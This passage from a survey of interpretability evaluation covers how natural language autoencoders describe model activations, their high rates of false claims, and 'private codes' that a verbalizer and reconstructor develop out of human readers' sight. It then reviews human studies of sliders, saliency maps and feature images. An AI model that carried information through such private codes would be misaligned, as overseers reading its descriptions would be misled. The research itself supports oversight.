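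If the verbalizer swapped "north" and "south" in all its descriptions and the reconstructor reversed the swap, every estimate would stay the same. Similarly, swapping the meanings of one lantern and two leaves every score in Lewis's game unchanged. English is therefore only one of many codes that would give the same reconstruction score.

The warm start selects English from the possible codes, and the penalty helps keep the pair using it. If the warm-started verbalizer would have given "north" a high probability, writing "south" instead incurs a large penalty. But the penalty gives much less protection where the warm-started verbalizer was uncertain. If it gave five kings' names about equal probability for a passage on Korean history, writing any of them incurs little penalty, so the pair can use the choice of name to encode something else.

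A person who reads the description is a third party to this game. Denamganaï compares this to training with one partner and then having to play with another. A reader can rely on the English meaning of "north" only if the two networks still use the word that way, and the fraction of variance explained doesn't measure whether they do.

### What the descriptions get right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved. They evaluated NLAs for three Claude models in five settings where they could predict what an activation should contain. Performance rose on all five tests, though sometimes only a little. On a classification test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A language model that read the original text would do well on all five tests, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs but don't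 show that an NLA finds anything a reader of the text would miss.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran stricter tests on open models. A separate language model answered questions about a text from the description alone. To check that it was relying on more than the general topic, they also gave it the description of a similar text with a different answer. For example, the texts might be "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question might be who lent the book. After the warm start, the model typically gave the correct answer two to three times as much probability with the right description as with the wrong one. A few hundred training steps later, the ratio was between 3 and 11. The descriptions had evidently come to carry details of the particular text.

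Editing the description of an activation can also change what a model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd. Replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on this model.

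### How often the claims are false

NLA descriptions also contain many false statements. In one example, the description of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the text supported about 64 per cent of claims about its theme, but only 28 per cent of claims that named a person or other entity and 24 per cent of claims about specific details. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

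Lek and colleagues found higher rates in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The last column includes claims that contradict the text and claims that it merely fails to support:

| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly (%) | Correct continuation chosen from ten (%) | Claims unsupported or contradicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
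| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 |

These descriptions are useful despite their many unsupported claims, because a false claim can convey something true. One text gives Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of the singer Jonn Hart. The description instead gives the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they still show the reader that the text is giving a person's real name.

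Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models and found that false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a flat rate for Claude models, though the two teams used different models and judges. Neither team found that better reconstruction made descriptions more truthful.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim in a token's description is more likely to be true if it also appears in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and they advise reading for recurring themes. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to make this a good test of any single claim.

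### A warm start on false summaries

If the code is in English because of the warm start, a different warm start should produce a different code. Other researchers tested this with Anthropic's released source code and Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the summaries that Claude wrote.

In the mildest version, they ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, as the Roman senator Cato did. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but joint training removed it completely in fewer than 100 of its roughly 780 steps. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. After 200 steps, only 0.6 per cent of descriptions still mentioned the city. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and words that don't vary with the activation take up space without helping the reconstructor.

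Training was much less effective against false statements that do vary with the text. For this version, Claude had to write things that were related to the text but untrue. About an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, it wrote that they came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. Another Claude model later rated the claims in each NLA's descriptions against the text, with partial credit for half-truths:

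| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods almost matched the normal one in reconstruction, scoring 0.68 against 0.70, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were still implausible. The normal NLA became less truthful as its reconstruction score rose, but it was still about ten times as truthful as the other, a difference the reconstruction scores don't reflect.

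The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that the reconstruction may depend mostly on a few true words. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it had to write falsehoods. Earlier research had found that the final paragraph of a description, which concerns that last word, matters far more to the reconstruction than the other paragraphs. When the researchers trained an NLA on final paragraphs alone, it reached 0.67 after 540 steps. The second explanation is that the false statements themselves may carry information. Claude's inventions depend on the text in front of it, so a reconstructor could learn to associate Portuguese fishing villages with Latin American textiles.

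The result for final paragraphs makes the first explanation more likely for most of the score. In that case the NLA communicates mainly through a few true words, not falsehoods, and surrounds them with filler that has little effect on the score. The experiment was also small, with one rather old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of what Anthropic used. Even the normal NLA was far less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6, although the Opus one explained less of the variance (0.61).

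### Codes that only the partner can use

Dingeto tested which claims in a description the reconstruction depends on. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims from descriptions produced by a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto then replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative and called the claim grounded if the change made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Reconstructions from the unedited descriptions scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only about 2 per cent of the specific claims were grounded, or between 1.6 and 4.2 per cent depending on how large a drop counts as noticeable.

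This is a lower bound, because the method misses a lot. In Dingeto's test, the reconstruction score detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Still, reconstruction held up under paraphrasing and got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of a description and very little on particular facts. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the gist, so many of the details were probably not in the activations.

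A different problem appeared in artificial texts, which Dingeto made by filling the slots of a fixed template so that the truth of every claim was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false statements that the reconstruction depends on. To take an invented example, whenever the price is high, a verbalizer might write that a merchant's cart is blue, whatever its actual colour. Changing "blue" to "red" would then spoil the reconstruction.

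In the affected slots, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 30 to 80 percentage points. One code used a slot whose content came after the activation's position in the text. The model had not yet processed that content, so the statement wasn't describing anything in the activation, and the pair was using the slot to send something else.

To test whether these codes were private, Dingeto trained another reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output. For the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims remained grounded, though they should have suffered too if the new reconstructor had simply been worse. Much like a human reader, an independent reconstructor can use the words' usual meanings but not the conventions specific to the verbalizer and its original reconstructor.

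The same method can separate private codes from false claims that are merely suggestive, like the title of the Korean chronicle:

| Wording in the description | True of the text? | Does changing it harm the partner's reconstruction? | Does it harm an independent one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true claim the reconstruction uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A false claim that suggests the right topic | No | Yes | Probably |
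| A private code | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Filler | Either | No | No |

The first two rows rely on ordinary English. Anyone who recognises the chronicle's title can connect it to Korean history, so it is useful without a private code. Only the third row relies on a code that the two networks developed together.

The evidence from NLAs for real language models is mixed. Dingeto trained one on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and found that 48 per cent of the words it stated were grounded, but only 6 per cent were true of the text. Private codes would produce that gap, though false words that suggest the right topic could also contribute to it.

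Tests on larger models have found little sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the fraction of variance explained fell only slightly. Denamganaï had an outside model reword descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The typical rewording shifted the reconstruction by 2.1 per cent of the distance to the description of a different conversation, while shuffling the words shifted it by 15.2 per cent. One rewording in twenty shifted it by more than 25 per cent, and Denamganaï couldn't tell from the text which ones would.

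These tests would catch a code that depends on exact wording but could miss one that depends on false content, because translating a false claim such as "the cart is blue" into French preserves the claim. Dingeto's low figure for grounded claims in the released Qwen NLA is some reassurance, since a claim that doesn't affect the reconstruction can't be a code, but that test's low sensitivity limits how much it can rule out.

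Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, and neither worked. The verbalizer raised its score by merging and rearranging sentences. What did work was to change the target model. During its training, Dingeto added small linear classifiers that had to predict chosen content from its activations:

total loss = ordinary prediction loss + *w* × loss of the added classifiers

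The weight *w* sets how much the extra task counts. After this extra training, new verbalizers stated the chosen content of the artificial texts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In the Pythia model, 44 to 46 per cent of the words that a new verbalizer stated were true of the text, up from 6 per cent. But the share of grounded words still exceeded the share of true ones by 33 percentage points, compared with 42 without the extra training, so much of the false wording that the reconstruction relied on remained. Newly trained probes read the same content more reliably than the verbalizer did. The method can therefore help someone check particular claims, provided developers choose the content in advance and build the extra objective into training. The method ensures that the activation contains the content, but not that the model uses it.

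### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, raises an objection that would apply even to an NLA with no private codes: a clause can help to pick out an activation without saying what the activation does. In their example, a description says that the model is deciding to soften bad news and that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would not worsen the reconstruction, and replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might worsen it very little.

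A clause about the activation's role can also affect the reconstruction, but its effect on the score depends on where it moves the estimate, not on whether it is true. Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion experiments this way. False claims related to the text helped the reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did, as one would expect if the score rewards proximity. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiments didn't test any claims about what the model was doing with it.

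They interpret the mouse experiment similarly, as showing that the word "mouse" leads the reconstructor to a direction that can change the rhyme. But the evidence that the activation affects the rhyme came from steering the model and looking at its output, not from the reconstruction score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves note that adding a "mouse" direction might just make that word more likely in general.

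Šekrst and Geld compare text descriptions of activations with people's explanations of their own choices. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers could tell that these explanations didn't match the original choice only because they had their own record of it. A fluent account of an activation likewise needs a check that doesn't depend on the account.

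Denamganaï measured something close to this, using the NLA's own reconstructor in place of a reader, by testing which of two descriptions produced an estimate closer to the real activation. The correct description did better than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with a single claim changed, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", the original did better only 60.2 per cent of the time, and the 95 per cent interval, from 47 to 73 per cent, includes chance. In most cases, the right activation could still be identified from a set of 40 using the altered description. Rewording a description without changing its claims altered the reconstruction more than making one of the claims false.

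The 60.2 per cent figure probably makes the reconstructor look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true, but Lek and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the claims from the released Qwen NLA lacked support in the text or contradicted it. In many comparisons, the altered claim may therefore have replaced one that was already false, giving no reason to expect the original to do better. The perfect score against other conversations doesn't have this weakness. All of these claims are about the conversation, so the result is only indirect evidence about claims about the model's plans or reasons.

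Šekrst and Geld's objection to the reconstruction score seems correct to me, but the line between identifying an activation and describing its role isn't always sharp. "The next line will end in 'rabbit'" helps identify the activation and also predicts what the model will write, which anyone can check by letting it continue. A claim about why the model chose the rhyme is harder to check. For such claims, Šekrst and Geld propose a test that uses the NLA itself. A researcher edits the clause and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the estimate doesn't change, the score doesn't support the clause. If it does, she adds the difference between the two estimates to the model's activation and checks whether the output changes as the clause predicts. They also propose printing claims about an activation's role separately and marking them as hypotheses until they pass such a test.

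### Rewarding information that the average hides

Another way to improve descriptions is to change what training rewards. Lek and colleagues noticed that the usual loss can ignore true and useful information. Imagine that activations can point in only four directions, right, left, up and down, with equal chances. A description that says "horizontal" rules out half of them. But right and left cancel out, so the average of the remaining directions is zero, as it was for all four. For activations and estimates of length one, the smallest possible average loss is

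2 − 2 × (length of the average activation that fits the description)

This is 2 with or without the word "horizontal", so the verbalizer gains nothing by including it.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation. The reconstructor receives the noisy version with the description and has to remove the noise. If the noisy vector lies halfway between right and up, the best estimate without a description is between the two. With the word "horizontal", the reconstructor can rule out up and move its estimate to the right, so training now rewards the verbalizer for including the word.

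On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, Lek and colleagues report that Flow-NLA kept much of the usual gain in useful information, with a smaller increase in false claims and fewer writing defects. This is progress, but the reward still depends on recovering an activation, and they acknowledge that it can favour unsupported wording. A false statement that reliably helps the reconstructor rule out certain directions would earn the same reward as a true one. Flow-NLA therefore still needs the independent tests that Šekrst and Geld want.

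### Using a verbalizer on vectors it wasn't trained on

A verbalizer that has learned only a narrow code for one model's activations should fail on other vectors. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* by applying the four NLAs that Anthropic released, without retraining, to lightly fine-tuned versions of the original models. Reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model, which is encouraging because fine-tuning often spoils probes. Reusing an NLA also avoids repeating the joint training, which took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for one model with 27 billion parameters. Because the test measured reconstruction, it shows that the verbalizer and reconstructor still work together, but not whether the verbalizer's statements are as accurate as before.

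They also returned to word analogies, using activations in place of word2vec embeddings. They computed vectors such as "king" − "man" + "woman" for more than 30,000 combinations and had the verbalizers describe the results. When they used the activation at the word itself, 80 to 87 per cent of descriptions contained the fourth word (here, "queen"). The added words ("king" and "woman") appeared often, but less often than the fourth word, and the subtracted word ("man") almost never appeared.

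With word2vec, the arithmetic usually returned one of the input words unless a rule excluded it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues needed no such rule. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because a description can mention several words and a nearest neighbour is only one. They also checked whether the answer came from the third word alone, as it often did with word2vec. When the description of that word never mentioned the answer, the combined vector still produced it 77 to 82 per cent of the time.

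A private code tied to whole, naturally occurring activations would be unlikely to follow addition and subtraction so well, so this is good evidence that the verbalizers use these words much as English speakers do. But it doesn't establish that "queen" was in the combined vector. A verbalizer is a complete language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it may draw inferences that go beyond the activation. It could have inferred "queen" from the directions for royalty and womanhood. A linear probe for "queen", applied to the same combined vector, would be much less able to make that inference.

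## Experiments with human readers

A heatmap, a slider or a description is useful only if people can draw correct conclusions from it. To test this, some researchers ask people how clear or trustworthy they find a display. Others ask people to predict something, such as which photograph will activate a unit, and check the answer. People can rate a display highly even if it doesn't improve their predictions, so ratings and prediction results need to be considered separately.

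### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people can work with the numbers in a latent code. Participants see a starting picture, a target picture and a slider for each number in the code. When they move a slider, the decoder immediately redraws the starting picture, and a percentage shows how well it matches the target. They have to reach a 90 per cent match, but may skip a target after 30 seconds of active trying.

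They used two sets of pictures for which they knew the true factors of variation. dSprites contains small black-and-white pictures of a shape, which vary in the kind of shape, its size, its rotation, and its horizontal and vertical position. Sinelines contains curves that combine a straight line with a wave:

x(t) = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

The five z's set the line's slope and height and the wave's height, frequency and phase.

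For each set, Ross and colleagues built a reference model whose five sliders control exactly these factors. They compared it with two models that had learned their own five-number codes. One was a plain autoencoder, which many researchers expect to learn unreadable codes. The other was a variational autoencoder, which has a better reputation for readability and whose training also keeps the codes close to a bell curve.

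For each set of pictures, fifteen people recruited online tried five targets with every model:

| Pictures | Model | Targets rebuilt (%) | Average time per target (seconds) | Difficulty, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 15 | 81 | 6.9 |
| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | 51 | 97 | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Reference model | 75 | 49 | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Plain autoencoder | 34 | 99 | 5.9 |
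| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | 63 | 53 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | Reference model | 83 | 70 | 4.0 |

Ranking the models by the share of targets people rebuilt gives the expected order on both sets. Times are less reliable, partly because they include attempts that people gave up on. On Sinelines, people were fastest with the variational autoencoder but rebuilt more targets with the reference model.

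Ross and colleagues also asked a few students to think aloud during the task. One student noticed that two of the variational autoencoder's sliders moved the shape diagonally, which is the kind of mixing that a rotated latent code produces. The student could still use these sliders, but needed more trial and error.

Handwritten digits have no known list of true factors, so the experiment compared five learned models on them, with fifteen people for each model. The required match was 75 per cent. People rebuilt 38 per cent of the targets with a plain autoencoder and 40 per cent with a variational one. They rebuilt 51 per cent with InfoGAN, a model that tries to separate the digit from the handwriting style without labels, and 62 per cent with a model trained to make the numbers in its code statistically independent. They did best, at 73 per cent, with a version of that last model that was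 trained with the digit labels and had a separate set of buttons for the digit.

The results for digits probably understate the differences between models, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who rebuilt none of the targets. With codes of ten numbers, they kept only 42 per cent of participants for the plain autoencoder but 88 per cent for the model with digit buttons. The reported completion rates were 35 and 71 per cent, but counting everyone they excluded as zero would lower them to about 15 and 62 per cent.

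### Agreeing on names

Ten computer science students also worked with the digit models while thinking aloud, and could type a name beside each slider. Half used codes of five numbers. In this group, an average of only 20 per cent named each slider of the plain autoencoder, and no slider received more than one name. Everyone in this group named at least one slider in each of the two models trained for independence.

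The students' four names for the digit buttons were "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit". They gave one slider of the same model five names, all related to turning or slanting. They agreed less about the model without digit labels. One student called its first slider "thickness" and another called it "closedness", while two more described it by the digits it turned into each other, as in "0-1". One student compared using this model to a matching game in which "you know what you mean but there's not an agreed upon word for it".

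That remark separates knowing what a slider does from having a name for it. A feature label combines the two. The student had learned what a slider did, and confirmed it whenever the decoder's picture changed as expected. A name for the slider is a convention among people, and the student could do the task without one. People can also agree on a name and still misread the slider, but here anyone who doubted the name "thickness" could move the slider and look.

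### What the feedback may teach

Moving a slider is an intervention, so the participant learns at once what it does, in which direction and by how much. The decoder never adapts to her, so she is discovering a decoding key, much as chemists did with litmus, rather than settling on a convention with another person, as Revere did with the sexton.

But a participant can also finish without learning anything about the code. Several students described moving a slider until the percentage stopped rising, then going on to the next one. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time. Students who understood the sliders knew roughly how far to move each one and could set them in a single pass.

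Ross and colleagues argue that people did better with some models because they understood them. Part of their evidence is that people improved most consistently over the session with the reference models and the model with digit buttons. With the plain autoencoder, people sometimes got worse, perhaps because they gave up. The model with digit buttons was also easier to use than its unlabelled counterpart, even though it could reproduce a wider range of digits. This doesn't fit another explanation Ross and colleagues considered, that some models were easier only because they produce a smaller range of pictures, which would make a lucky match more likely.

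This is reasonable evidence that people learn during the task, but it covers a very short period. For dSprites and Sinelines, the comparison is between the first two targets and the last two. Everyone saw the percentage feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of simply moving the sliders. It also can't show how long the learning lasts, because nobody came back on another day.

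### Guessing one number from examples

For comparison, Ross and colleagues gave other participants a more conventional test. They showed a picture and asked whether one hidden number in its code was low, medium or high, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The screen also showed example pictures for each level. After answering, participants learned whether they were right.

| Pictures | Plain autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | Reference model |
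|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (% correct) | 61 | 76 | 75 |
| Sinelines (% correct) | 81 | 67 | 65 |

On Sinelines, the plain autoencoder got the best score, even though people could hardly use it with sliders. Participants in the think-aloud sessions said they had looked for the example most like the picture in question, without forming any idea of what the number meant. The autoencoder's examples of "high" all looked alike, and so did its examples of "low", which made matching easy.

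The reference model had the opposite problem. A shape turned by almost a full circle looks the same as one that hasn't turned at all, so the highest and lowest values of "rotation" give the same picture. Even someone who knows that the number stands for rotation has to guess which value produced it. Similarly, a wave's frequency hardly shows if the wave is very shallow. These ambiguities do little harm when people use a slider to rebuild the target, because either value works.

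People were about equally confident with both models. On a five-point scale, their average confidence on dSprites was 3.99 for the plain autoencoder and 3.95 for the reference model, and on Sinelines it was 3.87 and 3.89, respectively. A high score on a matching test is weak evidence that readers have understood a code, and more confident readers may not have understood it any better.

### How people judge saliency maps

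A saliency map is a heatmap laid over a picture, where each spot's colour represents its supposed importance to a classifier's answer. Software can compute the map from the network in several ways, for instance from how much the answer's score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) found, in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, that the way a saliency map is drawn significantly affects how people judge it. They asked people whether a map lined up with an object in a picture, and drew the same kind of map as a continuous heatmap, as contour lines, or as a mask marking only the spots above a threshold. People were also more willing to accept a map that spilled over the edges of the object than one that missed part of it, and they preferred maps whose values were nearly all very high or very low.

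Deciding whether a map covers a dog is different from predicting the model's answer. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a map that covers a beagle reasonably well, although the model answers "grass". A viewer who read this map correctly would probably still conclude, wrongly, that the model had recognised the dog.

Ratings of trust have a similar weakness. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed maps from three versions of a classifier to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The first version had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its answer when someone alters the pixels slightly. The third also blurred some of its internal activations, which makes the maps smoother.

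Each student rated 60 maps from 1 to 5, without knowing which version each came from. The table also gives the accuracy of each version on unaltered pictures from the two collections in the study, which the students didn't see:

| Training | "Sufficient information" | "I trust the model's classification" | Accuracy on clothing pictures (%) | Accuracy on small photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
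| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9 | 90.9 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3 | 80.8 |

When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58 per cent chose the smoothed one as the easiest to understand, 27 per cent the adversarial one and 15 per cent the ordinary one. Many described the ordinary maps as noisy.

The students thus gave the lowest trust to the version that classifies unaltered pictures most accurately. They could still have been right about the individual pictures, and the other two versions do handle deliberately altered ones far better. But a cleaner map didn't indicate a more accurate classifier here, and it wasn't clearly more faithful either. Bhusal and colleagues tested whether removing the highlighted pixels changed the classifier's answers, and all three versions scored between 0.20 and 0.24 on both collections. The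 students never had to predict what a model would do, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the smoother maps would have helped them do that.

### Trust that is right or wrong

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) measured whether people's trust was justified. Their "attention" maps are saliency maps for a bird classifier, not transformer attention weights. They chose this task because earlier work had found that such maps match what matters to an image classifier, and they wanted to know whether even a faithful map helps people.

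They count a participant's trust as justified in two ways. Positive trust is the share of the model's correct answers that the participant expects to be correct. Negative trust is the share of its wrong answers that the participant expects to be wrong. The sum of the two, which they call reliance, can't be raised by trusting everything, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model is right about 80 birds out of 100:

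| Participant | Positive trust | Negative trust | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects every answer to be right | 80 of 80 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 100 |
| Tosses a coin | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 100 |
| Has learned where the model fails | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 150 |

Akula and Zhu recruited 180 people with no background in machine learning and assigned them at random to nine groups. Everyone first saw pictures with the model's answers. Five groups also saw saliency maps, each made by a different method, and three saw other kinds of explanation. The control group saw no explanation.

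The groups with saliency maps did not differ significantly from the control group in either kind of trust or in reliance. Two of the other explanations did better than the maps. One shows how important a named concept is to an answer, such as stripes to "zebra". The other, called a counterfactual explanation, shows what would have to change in the picture for the model to give a different answer. In a further test, people compared three networks of different quality on pictures that all three had classified correctly. Saliency maps again gave no advantage over no explanation when people judged which network was more reliable.

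The study measured satisfaction separately. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the saliency maps between 1.5 and 2.1, and the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4. Differences in confidence and understandability were not significant. The participants were apparently right to find the maps unhelpful, unlike the three students who trusted manipulated attention maps almost as much as unmanipulated ones.

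The title claims more than the experiment supports. With about 20 people in each group, a modest benefit could easily go undetected, and Akula and Zhu report whether the differences from the control group were significant but not how large they were. Maps might also help bird experts, or help people answer questions other than whether the model is right. But anyone who recommends saliency maps because they make people's trust better founded needs evidence that they do, and Akula and Zhu looked for that evidence and didn't find it.

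### Predicting what activates a unit

A common way to display a unit inside an image network is a feature image. Software starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the picture activates the unit as strongly as possible. The resulting images can show striking patterns of repeated eyes, fur or curves, but without extra constraints they look like static, so it isn't obvious how much a person can learn from them about the unit.

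Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could use reference images to predict what activates a unit. Participants saw reference images for a unit, then had to say which of two new photographs activates it strongly. For some units, the references were feature images made with a popular method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017. For others, they were photographs that activate the unit strongly or hardly at all. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right.

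In the first experiment, ten participants answered correctly 82 per cent of the time with feature images and 92 per cent with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often certain of their correct answers. Chance was 50 per cent, and people did little better than that without any references. A second experiment with 23 participants confirmed the advantage of photographs. With one strongly activating reference, accuracy was 65 per cent for a feature image and 73 per cent for a photograph.

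Feature images therefore give people usable information about a unit, but they work less well than the much simpler method of showing examples. This was true even for units the researchers had picked because their feature images looked clear. Those units were not significantly easier than random ones, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on which units were chosen.

The scores are an upper limit on how well people would do in ordinary use. Borowski and colleagues wanted participants to do as well as possible, so each pair contained one photograph with an extremely high activation and one with an extremely low one. Telling a strong response from a moderate one would be harder, just as hard negatives lower the score of a feature label. The reference photographs also have an advantage in this test because they come from the same collection as the new pictures. People may partly have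 matched them by appearance, as the participants did with Ross and colleagues' examples. Such matching still gave correct predictions about the unit, which is what the test was meant to measure. The test doesn't cover what the rest of the network does with the unit's output.

Newer feature images look much better. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adjust an image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of real photographs, instead of maximising the unit's activation. They tested the resulting images on 58 people in three tasks. In two of these, people rated from 1 to 5 how well an image fitted either a given word or photographs that activate the same unit. VITAL's images received far more high ratings than those from earlier methods in both tasks, but these ratings can't be marked right or wrong.

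In the remaining task, people saw an image for one of the network's output classes and described it in their own words. Software then scored how close the description was in meaning to the hidden class name, with higher scores for closer matches. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 above those of the other methods. At the fifth percentile, its images scored about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

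The new images are easier to recognise, but it is less clear that people learned more about the network from them. To make an image for the class "zebra", the software uses photographs of zebras as its reference, so the result may be recognisable partly because of the photographs rather than what the network responds to. Görgün and colleagues address a related problem for units inside the network by giving more weight to activations that are relevant to the unit. Repeating Borowski and colleagues' experiment with the new images, and with photographs as the comparison, would test more directly whether the images help people understand the network. Free descriptions are also scored against a class name that people already knew, and most units inside a network have no such name.

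### Does practice help?

Experience with image networks or feature images made no detectable difference to how well people did in Borowski and colleagues' second experiment. Most people apparently need no training to choose the photograph that resembles the examples.

Skilled readers of ordinary charts look at them differently from less skilled readers. In *Tell Me Without Telling Me* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 235 people answered questions about charts, some of them deliberately misleading. The charts were blurred, and people clicked to sharpen one small area at a time, which recorded where they looked. High scorers concentrated on a few areas, including the title and axis labels on some tests, while low scorers spread their clicks more widely. A program could predict from someone's clicks on a single chart whether they had scored high or low, with an average accuracy of 86 per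 cent.

People judged their own skill poorly. Some with slightly below-average scores on basic chart reading rated themselves about as highly as the best readers did, while others with fairly good scores rated themselves low. This is another reason to test readers' skill instead of asking them to rate it.

Chang and colleagues measured each participant once and provided no training, so the study can't show that looking at titles and axes makes people better readers. The habit also may not carry over to displays of neural networks. It could mislead readers there, because the axes of a t-SNE plot have no meaning and the title of an attention map may overstate what the weights support.

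Akula and Zhu followed people over several sessions, each with a round of examples and then a test. Reliance rose over time, but less with saliency maps than with no explanation. Only eight people took part, too few to compare so many kinds of display. None of these experiments tested saliency maps or latent codes for long enough to show whether months of regular use would make someone better at reading them.

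Teaching has had more success in chess. AlphaZero is a program that learned the game by playing against itself, and it plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked in its activations for concepts that strong players might not know. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines it had considered, and searched for a direction *v* that satisfies

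v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activation along the chosen line and z⁻ the activation along an inferior one. Among the directions that do, they took the one whose entries have the smallest total size. Such a direction comes without a name.

They then checked that each concept could be taught, using an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. They picked a version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. The student practised copying AlphaZero's choices on positions that exemplify the concept, then took a test on new ones. In a control condition, the student practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. The student improved much more after practising on the concept's own positions, so extra practice with a good teacher didn't explain all of the gain. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate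 concepts. A further check removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because human games could account for them too well, which left fewer than one in fifty of the original candidates.

Schut and colleagues then taught the concepts to people instead of a student network. They report that four chess grandmasters did better on positions for these concepts after the teaching phase than in a baseline test. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment with networks, because it only compares four people with their own earlier results. Their scores could also have risen because they had become familiar with the kind of puzzle or because the second set was easier.

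The result is still interesting because the grandmasters studied chess positions, in a notation they had used for most of their lives, rather than AlphaZero's activations or labels for those activations. The test was whether they could find AlphaZero's moves in new positions. Few people who look at a heatmap or a feature image know its subject as well, or have a comparable way to find out that they have misunderstood it.

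## Case reports: how auditors read internal states

The grandmasters could compare their moves with AlphaZero's, but people who audit a language model before its release rarely have known answers to compare with. When the model does something odd, they read its internal states for an explanation and then have to devise a separate check for each reading. The best-known check of this kind involves a question about Dallas.

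### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might identify Texas as the state and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

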